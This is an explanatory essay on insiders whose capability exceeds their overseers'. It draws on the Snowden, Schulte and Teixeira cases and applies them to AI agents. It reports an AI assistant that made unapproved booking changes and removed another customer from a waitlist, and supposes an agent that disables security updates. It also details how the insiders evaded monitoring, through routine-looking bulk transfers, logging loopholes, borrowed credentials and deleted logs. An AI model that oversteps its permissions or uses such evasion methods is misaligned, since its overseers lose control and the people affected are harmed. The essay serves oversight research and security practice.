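# Insiders more capable than their overseers, from system administrators to superhuman AI

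## What makes an insider more capable than the people watching?

An insider is a person or AI system that an organisation has trusted with access it could misuse. Bank tellers, payroll clerks, hospital receptionists and the engineers who keep a company's servers running are all insiders. An overseer is whoever has the job of watching, checking or correcting the insider, such as a manager, a security team, an auditor or a monitoring system. Neither term implies wrongdoing. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is similarly broad. It counts any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who left years ago.

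Supervision is easiest when the overseer knows the work at least as well as the person doing it. With computer systems, the overseer often knows less. A network's administrator usually knows more about it than the security team does, and far more than the executive they both report to. The insider's advantage over the overseer is called the capability gap. Organisations have had such gaps for as long as they have employed specialists, mostly without disaster. They now also give accounts, tools and tasks to AI systems, some of which do parts of the work better than the people who check them.

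### Privileged access

Ordinary users of a computer system can open their own files and run the programs their jobs require. Privileged access means rights beyond those, such as a system administrator's power to configure the system and read other people's files. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users may not perform. Under this definition, trust follows from authorisation, whether or not anyone has looked into the person's character.

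Most privileged functions are mundane. CSF Tools' *Least Privilege — Privileged Functions*, which reproduces part of a NIST security standard, lists creating accounts, installing patches, changing configuration settings, checking system integrity and managing cryptographic keys. Somebody has to do these things, because new staff need accounts on their first morning and a flaw in a server's software remains until someone with permission to patch it does so.

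The same rights extend to the security team's own tools. The Australian Signals Directorate is Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, and its *Privileged user accounts* defines such accounts as able to modify event logs and security settings as well as ordinary configurations. An event log records who did what on a computer and when, so an investigator will want it early. A security team would rather nobody could alter it, but someone must have the power to step in when logs fill a disk, logging software breaks, or a protective program blocks a legitimate one. An organisation can divide that power among several people or grant it for an hour at a time.

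The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Thwarting an Internal Hacker* that no system can do without trusted people, and that replacing them with computers only moves the trust to whoever designs, installs and maintains the computers. His example is Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor who worked on servers at the US mortgage company Fannie Mae. The company fired Makwana on 24 October 2008 but left Makwana's network access on until the end of the day. Before leaving, Makwana planted a script set to erase everything on the company's 4,000 servers on 31 January. Another programmer found it a week later, which Schneier attributes to pure luck.

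### Four parts of the gap

An insider can be ahead of an overseer in four ways, and most real insiders are ahead in more than one.

- Access: a payroll administrator can open every salary record in the firm, while the manager who supervises her can open six.
- Knowledge of the system and its controls: a warehouse clerk of twenty years' standing knows which shelves the annual stocktake skips.
- Technical skill: a department head who cannot program signs off a programmer's code.
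- Speed or volume: an administrator makes 200 changes a week, and the reviewer has time to read ten of them.

The division matters because the remedies differ. The firm can close a gap in access with a rule that takes away the payroll administrator's right to see records she does not need, or gives her manager the same view, and the change takes effect the same day. No rule will enable the department head to read code. The firm can hire someone who reads code, but that person is a second insider of the same kind and also needs oversight. Or it can look for checks that do not depend on reading the code.

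Knowledge and speed fall somewhere between. An organisation can write down how its systems work and move staff around so that no one person is the only expert. This is slow, and people who built a system tend to know things about it that nobody recorded. To keep up with a faster insider, a firm can hire more reviewers. The reviewer in the example sees one change in twenty, so nineteen colleagues working at the same pace would cover the rest, but few firms will pay twenty people to check one. They could instead make the administrator work more slowly, but they would then lose some of the output they hired the administrator to produce.

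Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, drew a related distinction between kinds of attack in *Insider Attacks* (2007). Those that exploit privileged access are the easiest to address with technical remedies, such as tighter access rules, more layers of defence and intrusion detection software. Attacks that exploit inside knowledge are harder to stop, since some insiders know what the detection software looks for and at what threshold it raises an alarm. Bellovin's answer is a principle of cryptography, published by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Bellovin presents this as an ideal, but where designers achieve it, the insider's knowledge is much less useful.

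Bellovin's remaining category is abuse of authority, in which insiders do something they are allowed to do, but for a bad reason. The example is a professor who raises former students' grades for money. The professor has permission to submit grade changes and so breaks no access rule, and Bellovin thinks technology can do little here beyond keeping copious logs. Other defences are procedural, such as audits or a second person's approval. But a second person who lacks the skill to judge the student's work cannot tell a deserved change from a bought one. A pattern of too many changes, or a bank deposit that matches the date of one, may still expose the professor to an overseer who doesn't know the subject.

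The four parts also don't stay separate, because an insider can use skill to gain access. Bellovin notes that a skilled insider can exploit faulty software to reach files that nobody gave them permission to see. Restricting access is therefore a little harder than it looks. A rule about access works only while someone can tell whether it still holds, and that may take the very skill the overseer lacks. In the Fannie Mae case, cutting off Makwana's account when he was dismissed would have taken only a rule, but it was another programmer who found the script once it was in place.

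### Insiders as betrayers of trust

Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, use the word "insider" more narrowly. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies it only to someone "who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". The organisation trusts the insider with access to things it values, such as data, premises or its reputation. The insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access, or intending to exploit it, in ways that can cause harm. On this definition, an honest administrator is not an insider. The broader sense is more convenient for questions of oversight, because an overseer has to decide how closely to watch an administrator before anyone knows whether the administrator will betray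 that trust.

Martin and Mercer then extend the definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". They mostly sidestep the worry that betrayal seems to need a mind with motives. They treat intention as something that varies among insiders, and a human insider can do harm unwittingly. In an AI system, what they call intention may lie in its design or its instructions, or may emerge without anyone having specified it. They also deny that a language model's misleading answers are evidence of deceitful intent in the human sense. This approach seems reasonable for a security team, which has to deal with what an account did on its network before it can settle why.

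Security terminology had already partly covered the change. One of the NIST glossary's definitions of "user" is an entity, "human or machine", that the system identifies and holds accountable for its actions. Guidance for insider-threat programmes has changed more slowly. CISA revised its main guide in September 2026, but SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the new material on AI covers its use to deceive employees and leaves out AI systems as insiders themselves. Several security executives told SecureWorld that this was a gap. The omission is clear, although some of those executives work for companies that sell tools for managing machine accounts.

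Martin and Mercer also offer a simple model of personnel security, the discipline that deals with human insiders. It has three parts:

- Pre-trust measures come before the organisation grants access. For people these include checks on identity, criminal record and work history.
- In-trust measures come afterwards, and include monitoring, support for staff, and confidential channels through which colleagues can report a worry.
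- Foundations, such as governance and culture, support everything else.

They suggest that tests of an AI system's behaviour before deployment could stand in for vetting, and that a model card, a developer's description of a model and its test results, could serve as a kind of CV. They concede that none of the usual checks on job applicants applies directly to AI.

The capability gap weakens some safeguards more than others. A vetting officer can confirm that a candidate's degree is real without being able to do the candidate's job. But Martin and Mercer point out that most known human insiders turned against their organisations after joining, though those who were never caught may be different. A clean record at hiring is therefore weak evidence of later loyalty, and organisations must rely heavily on measures taken after access is granted, where an overseer who cannot follow the work is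 at the greatest disadvantage. Martin and Mercer add that there is limited evidence that many established practices in personnel security work, even for people.

### How an AI agent becomes an insider

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes how such systems fit into an organisation. The agent needs credentials, the secret keys or tokens by which other systems recognise it. It also needs tools, such as an email account, a database or a payment system, and permission to use them. Someone then gives it a task, such as minimising a server's downtime,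 and leaves it to work out the steps. Some agents create further agents to handle parts of the job.

An agent can gain the powers of a trusted employee without anyone deciding to appoint one. The agencies imagine a firm that deploys an agent to manage purchasing. For convenience, the firm gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

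People also accumulate access when they change jobs and nobody cancels their old rights, which security staff call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to have access to more information than human ones on average, because organisations deploy AI to get through large volumes of data quickly. Some of the gap in access and speed is therefore deliberate. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and advise using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

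In the purchasing example, the harm comes from an outsider who has taken control of the agent. Harm can also come from the agent itself if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. An AI system can have this propensity before it causes any harm, like a cashier who would steal if the camera failed.

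Misalignment need not involve anything like malice. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they force a restart. In a later notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small real case that ABC News had reported on 10 August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It had carried out the user's request, but by means the user had not explicitly approved, and it could not undo the other customer's removal.

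Misalignment and the capability gap are separate problems that are dangerous mainly in combination. An overseer who can follow everything a misaligned system does has a good chance of catching and correcting it. A more capable system whose goals match its users' goals may still make mistakes, but it has no reason to hide them. To a less capable overseer, though, the work of a loyal insider and a disloyal one may look the same.

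What can a less capable overseer do? Organisations have decades of experience with human insiders, and some of the failures are publicly documented in detail, including that of Edward Snowden, who took classified files from the US National Security Agency while working there as a contractor. Would what works with human insiders also work with AI, whose lead in skill and speed may keep growing while the people watching stay much the same?

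## How did Edward Snowden get past the NSA's monitoring?

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's own secret networks. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing NSA documents about surveillance programmes, which came from Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor in Hawaii. Most of the public evidence suggests that Snowden used common tools, had a job that made his copying look like work, and knew where the agency was not looking. This explanation is more ordinary than the popular story of a gifted technician who outwitted an agency full of experts.

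The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Staff spent two years on it but did not interview Snowden, his co-workers or his supervisors, to avoid disturbing a possible trial. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews others had conducted with the co-workers and supervisors, so parts of the review's account of Snowden's working life are third-hand.

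Some of it is also wrong, according to Barton Gellman, a journalist who received documents from Snowden and discloses this. In The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, Gellman disputes the committee's published summary. The committee wrote that Snowden left army training because of shin splints and never obtained the equivalent of a high school diploma. Gellman had seen army papers that record stress fractures in both legs, and a Maryland test report that gives the diploma's number and date. These disputes concern Snowden's honesty more than what happened on the NSA's computers, for which the committee could draw on the agency's own written reconstruction. Still, they suggest the committee was ready to believe the worst of him.

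The committee portrays Snowden as a disgruntled employee who was not legally a whistleblower, because he went to the press without using official channels. Snowden says he acted out of concern for privacy.

### From Hawaii to Hong Kong

Snowden left the CIA in 2009 to work at the NSA as a systems administrator for a contractor that Dell bought that year. The NSA's security office checked his record in a clearance database shared by the intelligence agencies, found nothing against him and approved his access. According to the committee, a later entry on his record led the CIA to refuse him access to its own information in 2010. The NSA had checked too early to see the entry, and the database's alert for such changes was not working properly. Investigators who completed a routine reinvestigation of Snowden in 2011 did not speak to his CIA supervisors, and their only character references were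 his mother and his girlfriend. It is unclear whether the NSA would have acted differently with better information, but these lapses had nothing to do with Snowden's technical ability.

At the end of March 2012 Snowden moved to the NSA's site in Hawaii, still working for Dell. In June he installed a software patch that crashed a group of servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network. A senior manager in technical support emailed several administrators to ask who had done it. This hints that managers could not easily see who had changed what, though emailing may just have been the quickest way to find out.

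The committee dates the start of Snowden's unauthorised mass downloading to 12 July 2012, but officials told Reuters that he was downloading documents about surveillance as early as April. In emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a page-by-page criticism of the committee's report, the journalist Marcy Wheeler notes that Snowden has described the July copying as part of his job of transferring documents. If Snowden's account is right, some of what the committee counts as theft began as assigned work, and at first there was even less for anyone to notice.

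Snowden started with two bulk-download tools that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He then used his administrator's rights to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. In the autumn he applied for a job in the NSA's hacking unit. The committee says he passed the entrance test because he had found the questions and answers among the files he had taken, though Gellman doubts that someone with Snowden's experience needed them. He turned the job down over pay. In December he first tried to contact the journalist Glenn Greenwald, using a pseudonym.

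In late March 2013 Snowden started a job as an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, at a different NSA building in Hawaii. The job gave him access to more documents, and he took many of those too. On 15 May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. His leave ended on Friday 31 May. Booz Allen started looking for him on Monday 3 June and reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on Wednesday 5 June, the day Greenwald published the first article.

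As far as the public record shows, Snowden drew official attention only when he failed to return from leave. By the committee's dating, that was almost eleven months after the first mass download.

### What the overseers could see

The NSA logged every action that users took on ordinary desktop workstations, and it had alerts for abnormal network traffic. According to the committee, Snowden copied large quantities of data without triggering these alerts because his legitimate work involved moving large amounts of data between internal servers. Very large transfers were therefore normal for an administrator in his post.

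The committee notes in a footnote that Snowden had authority to move large quantities of data around the network, but not to take data from it with the intention of disclosing it. A permitted transfer and a forbidden one could therefore look the same at the moment of copying, because the difference lay in what he meant to do next. This is close to what Bellovin calls abuse of authority. To catch it, an overseer would have had to ask which task each transfer served, then check the answer with whoever had set the task.

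At some point in 2012, a fellow systems administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more than most employees' drives and asked him what he was doing. Snowden named a task consistent with his job, and the matter seems to have ended there. The colleague did the same kind of work, so he probably had the skill to check the answer. But administrators do keep large collections of files, and checking would have meant treating a co-worker as a suspect.

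Intelligence officials said the NSA briefly challenged Snowden on what may have been a separate occasion, but he carried on, according to *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Durango Herald. They could not explain why bulk-copying software on a highly classified system had not been an obvious warning. The committee's account partly explains this, since administrators had legitimate uses for such tools.

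Snowden also knew what the NSA recorded. In August 2012 he asked for a type of workstation that, the committee says, opened up a loophole. The request would not have stood out, because such machines were common at the site and needed no special approval. The committee found no evidence that the NSA knew of this weakness. When he became an analyst, his new desk had no such machine, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours to take documents out. His new job gave him no reason to go there, and anyone who had compared his movements with his duties might have wondered about it, even without expertise in computers.

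Monitoring in Hawaii also lagged behind other sites. After a soldier passed hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks in 2010, the White House told the intelligence agencies to install software that detects unusual behaviour by users. Dawn's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), a Reuters story, reports that Hawaii didn't have the newest version, mainly because the site lacked the bandwidth to run it well. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, later said that the NSA would probably have detected Snowden much sooner at its Maryland headquarters, though nobody can test that. Software that looks for unusual behaviour might also have missed an administrator who routinely moved files in bulk.

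Snowden came under closer human supervision as an analyst, but it covered different files from the ones he took. His supervisor at Booz Allen later explained in The Cipher Brief that analysts could search the NSA's intercepted communications and that two auditors checked every search. Snowden took presentations, training materials and draft documents, but apparently no raw intercepts. He could reach the files he took without using the audited system, so the auditors could have missed him even if they did their job perfectly.

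The same supervisor recalls that Snowden twice asked how to get access to data from PRISM, a programme that collected communications from US internet companies. The requests seemed reasonable because the team's counterparts at headquarters had that access. The supervisor also thinks it possible that nobody fully revoked Snowden's administrator rights when he left one part of the agency on a Friday and started in another on the Monday. The committee does not rule out this guess. The fellow administrator who asked about the full drive and the supervisor who answered the questions about PRISM worked in different parts of the agency, months apart, and had no reason to discuss Snowden with each other.

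### Other people's credentials

Snowden also reached files through his colleagues. The clearest evidence is *Congressional Notification* (Bauman, 2014), a memo from the NSA's legislative affairs director to the House Judiciary Committee. An NSA civilian had admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, which identifies a user to the network, to open classified information. The civilian knew that the agency had denied Snowden this access. He also typed his password at Snowden's terminal, and Bauman says Snowden captured it without his knowledge.

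Snowden had denied stealing passwords a few weeks earlier, in response to a Reuters report that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins by saying he needed them for his work (ABC News, *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords*, 2014). Official accounts do not confirm that number. Bauman wrote that the matter implicated three people but gave details only for the civilian, and the House committee refers to "several" co-workers.

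The civilian's admission is strong evidence that he lent the certificate, since it was against his own interest and he later resigned while the NSA was moving to dismiss him. The admission is not evidence that Snowden captured the password, because the civilian did not notice that happening, and Bauman does not explain how the NSA knew. The loan alone, a favour from a trusted colleague, was enough to give Snowden access to files the NSA had decided he should not see. The logs would presumably have recorded whatever he then opened as the colleague's activity.

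### What the NSA could count

The House Intelligence Committee's figure of 1.5 million documents is an estimate, not a count of files on recovered drives. The committee itself called it an estimate when it released the report in December 2016. The figure covers two classified networks and excludes 374,000 blank documents that Snowden also downloaded.

Keith Alexander, the NSA's director until 2014, said in an interview quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Still Has No Idea How Many Documents Snowden Took* that the agency could accurately count the documents Snowden had "touched" and might have downloaded, more than a million, but not those he took with him. Michael Flynn, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said officials assumed that Snowden had taken everything he could reach. In The Intercept's *Keith Alexander Unplugged* (2014), Greenwald called an earlier figure of 1.7 million "a pure fabrication".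 That goes too far if the agency was counting files Snowden had touched, but the figure was little better than a guess at how many he took.

Alexander estimated that Snowden gave journalists between 50,000 and 200,000 documents, according to The Gazette's *NSA chief says Snowden leaked up to 200,000 secret documents* (2013), a Reuters story.

The NSA could later work out much of what Snowden had done on its network, so it had kept useful records. It lost track of the files when they left the network. The records were little use while he was still copying, because no alert or suspicion had led anyone to go through them.

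### How far ahead was he?

Shortly after Snowden fled, an interviewer asked Alexander whether he understood why the system had not raised an alarm. "No, I don't," he replied (ABC News, *General Keith Alexander, Director, National Security Agency on ABC "This Week"*). In February 2014, Clapper explained the case to the Senate Armed Services Committee as a "perfect storm". He said Snowden was a "highly skilled" professional who was good at "staying below the radar" and whose job let him range across many databases. The House Intelligence Committee, however, wrote that Snowden gathered files by several methods, "none of which required advanced computer skills".

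An intelligence chief explaining a failure has a motive to call Snowden an expert, and a committee that wanted to belittle him had a motive to deny it. The investigators whose findings the New York Times reported are harder to dismiss, because their conclusion embarrassed their own side. They found the copying unsophisticated, thought the NSA should have detected it easily, and noted that the WikiLeaks files were leaked by similar means nearly three years earlier.

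The two descriptions also partly concern different things. The committee was describing how Snowden gathered files inside the network, while Clapper was also talking about how he avoided detection. Avoiding detection may have taken more skill, but outsiders cannot judge because, as The Intercept reported, much of the explanation of how he took the information remains secret.

Of the four parts of the capability gap, access helped Snowden most. His administrator's rights let him open other people's drives, his job as an analyst gave him access to more documents, and he used a colleague's certificate to open files that the NSA had decided he should not see. The agency had granted most of this access itself and could have granted less.

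Snowden probably got away with it for so long because he understood the controls. He knew which actions the NSA logged, and he used a weakness that the agency apparently had not noticed. This gave him an advantage over his overseers, but it did not depend on rare ability. He worked with the machines every day, and another administrator at the site could have spotted the same loophole and reported it.

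The argument that Snowden had more technical skill than his overseers is much weaker. He was competent, but he only wrote simple scripts that listed the pages he wanted and let the software collect them. Many people at the NSA could have done the same, and could have recognised what he was doing if they had been looking. Despite its reputation, Snowden's case is therefore poor evidence about insiders whose work no overseer could follow.

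Speed only partly explains how Snowden avoided detection. The copying was "quite automated", as one official put it, and ran while he did his day job, so no person could have kept up by reading what he copied. The NSA also had automated monitoring, but it failed to pick him out because large transfers were part of his job, a reason that would have applied at almost any speed.

The committee listed some relatively simple measures that it thought would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he could take. The NSA could have automatically detected malicious use of bulk-download tools, disabled removable storage on the computers of staff who did not need it, and required a second person for transfers to such storage. It did adopt such controls after 2013, though slowly. Disabling removable storage is the most convincing measure because it works whether or not anyone understands what the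 user is doing. Detecting malicious use of a download tool is hard when administrators have honest uses for the same tool. A second person helps only if they check what is being transferred and why. Snowden's fellow administrator noticed the full drive and asked about it, but apparently accepted a plausible answer.

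## Did tighter controls after 2013 close the gap?

The NSA began work on new controls in June 2013 and called the programme Secure the Net. The programme eventually had 40 measures, which the agency sorted into tighter controls on computer systems, tighter controls on data and closer oversight of staff.

The planned changes would reduce the number of administrators and divide the rest into tiers, each with only the rights its tasks required. Access to a data centre would require two authorised people, and logging in as an administrator would require two separate proofs of identity. Software would monitor how administrators and other privileged users used their rights.

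Many of the tighter controls addressed what Snowden had done. For instance, a password captured from a colleague is less useful when logging in also requires a second proof of identity. But this requirement does little to stop a colleague from logging in for someone as a favour.

In Congress, the House Intelligence Committee also directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its top tier of administrators and some of the next tier. The rule requires a second authorised person to be present for a sensitive action or to approve it. The committee wanted the Director of National Intelligence to try to reduce the number of top-tier administrators across all the intelligence agencies.

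### Alexander's plan to cut administrators

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, promised a more drastic change on 8 August 2013, when he told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its system administrators by about 90 per cent, though "not fast enough". Snowden had been one of about 1,000 such administrators, according to a Reuters report in The Fiscal Times. Alexander planned to automate much of their work and move to a cloud system in which machines would transfer and store sensitive data. The Washington Times (2013) quoted him as saying that people had been "doing what machines are probably better at doing".

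In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) asked whether any administrator believed that software could take over 90 per cent of the job. He thought the NSA would still need thousands of administrators and that some would leak. He objected less to the aim of trusting fewer people. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence and noted that two-person control can double personnel costs.

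Automation also has a drawback that neither man mentioned in these remarks. If 100 administrators run what once took 1,000, each can access more and has fewer colleagues doing similar work who might notice something odd, as a fellow administrator did with Snowden's overfull drive.

### The audit of August 2016

The best public evidence of what happened next is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit Congress required. The government released it in 2017 with heavy redactions. From January to July 2016, the auditors examined seven of the 40 measures, chosen because the risks were higher there. They visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data centre and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites at random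 or include Hawaii, so what they saw in the machine rooms may not be true of other sites.

They judged that the NSA had carried out two of the measures effectively, two partly and three not effectively.

| Measure | Verdict | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of administrators | Effective | The NSA finished the model in December 2014 and had a policy that defined each level of access |
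| Counting administrators and removing rights they did not need | Effective | The NSA sorted administrators into three tiers |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk administrators could still log in without it |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effective | Monitoring did not cover all privileged users |
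| Fewer privileged users | Not effective | The number rose |
| Fewer data transfer agents | Not effective | The number rose |

Data transfer agents are staff allowed to move data on or off a system using removable storage, such as a USB drive. Snowden's case had drawn attention to how many of them there were.

The two-person measure on this list governs only entry to rooms. It makes it harder for one person to tamper with a server or remove a disk. It doesn't restrict an administrator who logs in from elsewhere, and Snowden did his copying from workstations.

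The NSA could not show auditors how many privileged users it had before the breach. It had given a figure to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in June 2013, but officials said the figure came from a hand-kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. The list of data transfer agents, also kept by hand, had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes Marcy Wheeler, who saw two possible explanations. Either someone at the NSA had made the lists unavailable, if they had ever properly existed, or an adversary had destroyed them to hide who else could carry files out. The published audit contains no evidence of sabotage, and offices often lose hand-kept lists. But even if the lists were just lost, the NSA had no reliable record in June 2013 of who else held the kind of access Snowden had used.

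To count its privileged users, the NSA took privileged access away from a group of them between July and September 2013 and made them apply by email to get it back. The deputy chief information officer told the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General that the choice of users had been arbitrary. The auditors thought the NSA should have used the resulting total as a starting point for cuts, but the NSA reported it as a reduction. The NSA recorded the measure as completed in July 2013, the same month the first users began applying to get their access back. The number of privileged users then rose steadily, according to a timeline that runs to May 2016.

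Something similar happened with data transfer agents (DTAs). In January 2014, under a measure called "Reduce the Number of Authorized DTAs", the NSA made everyone who wanted the role apply again. By March it had received fewer requests than its estimate of the old total. Officials declared the measure complete, although they admitted that they could not substantiate the estimate. The number of approved agents rose over the next twelve months. The deputy chief information officer said that the exercise was meant to identify and vet the agents properly, not to reduce their number.

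Censors blacked out the figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large either rise was. Better counting may explain part of the increase, if the list now included people whose rights nobody had recorded before. The NSA may also have had more systems to run.

The same deletions make it hard to tell exactly how much of Alexander's planned 90 per cent cut in system administrators took place. System administrators are only some of the privileged users, so their number could have fallen while the total rose. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the audit, said that the NSA had "culled" its system administrators. The auditors confirm that the agency took privileged access from people who did not need it, but nothing in the published text suggests that around 900 administrators lost theirs. The plan appears to have led to some cuts and more orderly tiers of access.

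### The NSA's reply

The auditors blamed the failures on the lack of a strategy. The NSA had not decided in advance what finishing a measure would involve, and it did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, when most of the programme was supposed to be over. In some cases officials wrote the internal report on a measure after they had declared it complete. The agency told Congress in June 2015 that it had finished 34 of the 40 measures, but the auditors found that it had reported some as complete when they were only partly done. The House Intelligence Committee reported that, by the agency's own account, four were still outstanding in August 2016.

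Gregory Smithberger, the NSA's chief information officer, replied that the agency had made extensive progress in a short time and considered it "a good news story". He wrote that there were "no silver bullets" in network security and that no plan could completely eliminate the potential for harm. He objected to a sentence reporting his deputy as saying that the NSA cared more about taking action than about assessing specific risks. He wanted the auditors to call the approach tactical, or a reaction to an urgent threat.

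The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General agreed that nobody can eliminate insider risk and that the NSA had acted under pressure, but it did not change its wording. That seems right. Smithberger's point about risk is true, but the auditors had asked whether the NSA had done what it told Congress it had done, and the fact that no measure removes all risk does not explain an unlocked server rack. The NSA accepted all the recommendations, but its plans still left some administrators without two-stage login and some privileged users without automated monitoring.

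### Why overseers had to take the insiders' word

To cut privileged access, an overseer has to know who has it and what each person needs it for. Every system keeps some record of its users' rights, but on a network the size of the NSA's, an overseer needs administrators to extract and interpret those records. No computer records why each person needs access, so the NSA found out by asking users to justify theirs.

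Suppose an administrator asks for full rights on a group of servers because she has to restart them when the overnight backup fails. The official reviewing her request has never run a backup and cannot tell whether lesser rights would be enough. If he refuses and the backup fails, he will be blamed, whereas approving has no visible consequence. Most officials would approve, and they would receive more such requests the next year as the number of servers grew.

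This explanation fits what the auditors found, but they did not test it, and the published text does not reproduce the emails. The auditors recommended that approvers follow consistent procedures based on what the mission needed, which suggests that the approvers had been deciding case by case. The officials who chose which administrators would be the first to get two-stage login said they had followed no formal process either.

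Monitoring software indirectly has the same weakness. Someone must define what normal privileged work looks like, and the people who know are the ones the software will monitor. An honest administrator can describe this work well, but she will naturally describe her own habits as normal, including the careless ones.

Some of the failures in the audit were lapses in ordinary housekeeping, which the capability gap does not explain. Locking a rack, for example, takes no knowledge of computing, and a security guard can check it. More skilled overseers would not necessarily have done better at such tasks.

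The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, nine years after Secure the Net began. Inspectors also found that system security plans, which describe a system and its controls, were often inaccurate or incomplete. When a plan is wrong, an overseer must ask the administrator how the system works.

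The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported 13 findings by an outside accounting firm that had tested the agency's information security up to May 2025. These findings are weaker evidence because they concern security in general, and auditors of a large agency nearly always find something.

None of this shows whether the new controls have stopped anyone, because a deterred insider leaves no trace. The NSA's next public disaster came in August 2016, when someone calling themselves the Shadow Brokers announced that they had a collection of NSA hacking tools, but FCW reported the following year that it was still unclear whether an insider had supplied them. Two breaches elsewhere in the US government are better documented. Neither organisation involved was part of Secure the Net, but both had had ample opportunity to learn from Snowden's leaks.

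### Joshua Schulte at the CIA

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and had administrator rights on the network where the developers kept their work. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the tools under the name Vault 7. Prosecutors said Schulte had copied the files in April 2016.

By their account, the trouble began with a feud between Schulte and a colleague, after which managers moved him to another branch. He then used his administrator's rights to restore his control of a project he had been taken off. Managers noticed, warned him, and transferred administrators' rights from the developers to another division. But one of Schulte's ways into the system still worked. He used it to recover his old access, then copied the backups and deleted logs of what he had done. He left the CIA that November.

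The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reported in October 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden published part of its report in 2020. The task force called the centre's day-to-day security "woefully lax". Users shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on removable storage, and the system did not monitor what users did. Estimates of the loss ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes, which suggests that nobody knew how much had been taken. The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, and the task force thought that if the files had gone secretly to a foreign state, the agency might still have been unaware.

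It also criticised the CIA for moving too slowly on safeguards after breaches at other agencies. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee had cited one example, a finding by the CIA's inspector general that even privileged users of the agency's main systems did not yet need a second proof of identity to log in.

At Schulte's first trial, in 2020, the jury convicted him of contempt of court and lying to investigators but could not agree on the main charges. At the second, in 2022, he represented himself and argued that hundreds of people had access to the files and could have taken them. The jury convicted him on all nine counts. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, mostly for the theft and leak, and the rest for possessing images of child sexual abuse. The CIA had made his argument possible, because when people share an administrator's password, a log can show what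 the account did without showing who was using it.

The CIA failed mainly in controlling access. It let developers administer the system that held their own work and gave them the power to delete the evidence. A copy of the logs on a machine Schulte could not reach would have been useful even to someone who did not fully understand them.

Second, managers saw Schulte restore rights they had taken away, which is about as clear a warning as an overseer can get. They acted on it, but their response was incomplete. Skill played a larger part here than it had with Snowden, because locking Schulte out meant finding every route into the system that he could still use, and he knew the system better than they did.

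### Jack Teixeira in the Air National Guard

Jack Teixeira maintained computer and communications systems for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him a top secret clearance and an account on a network that carried intelligence from across the government. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with acquaintances on Discord, an online chat service. He typed it out at first and later posted photographs of printed documents. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty the next year, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

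In September 2022 a colleague saw Teixeira take notes on classified intelligence and put a note in his pocket, and his supervisors told him to stop taking notes. In October they ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 another member of the unit saw him reading material unrelated to his work. Supervisors recorded these incidents in memos, but he kept his access.

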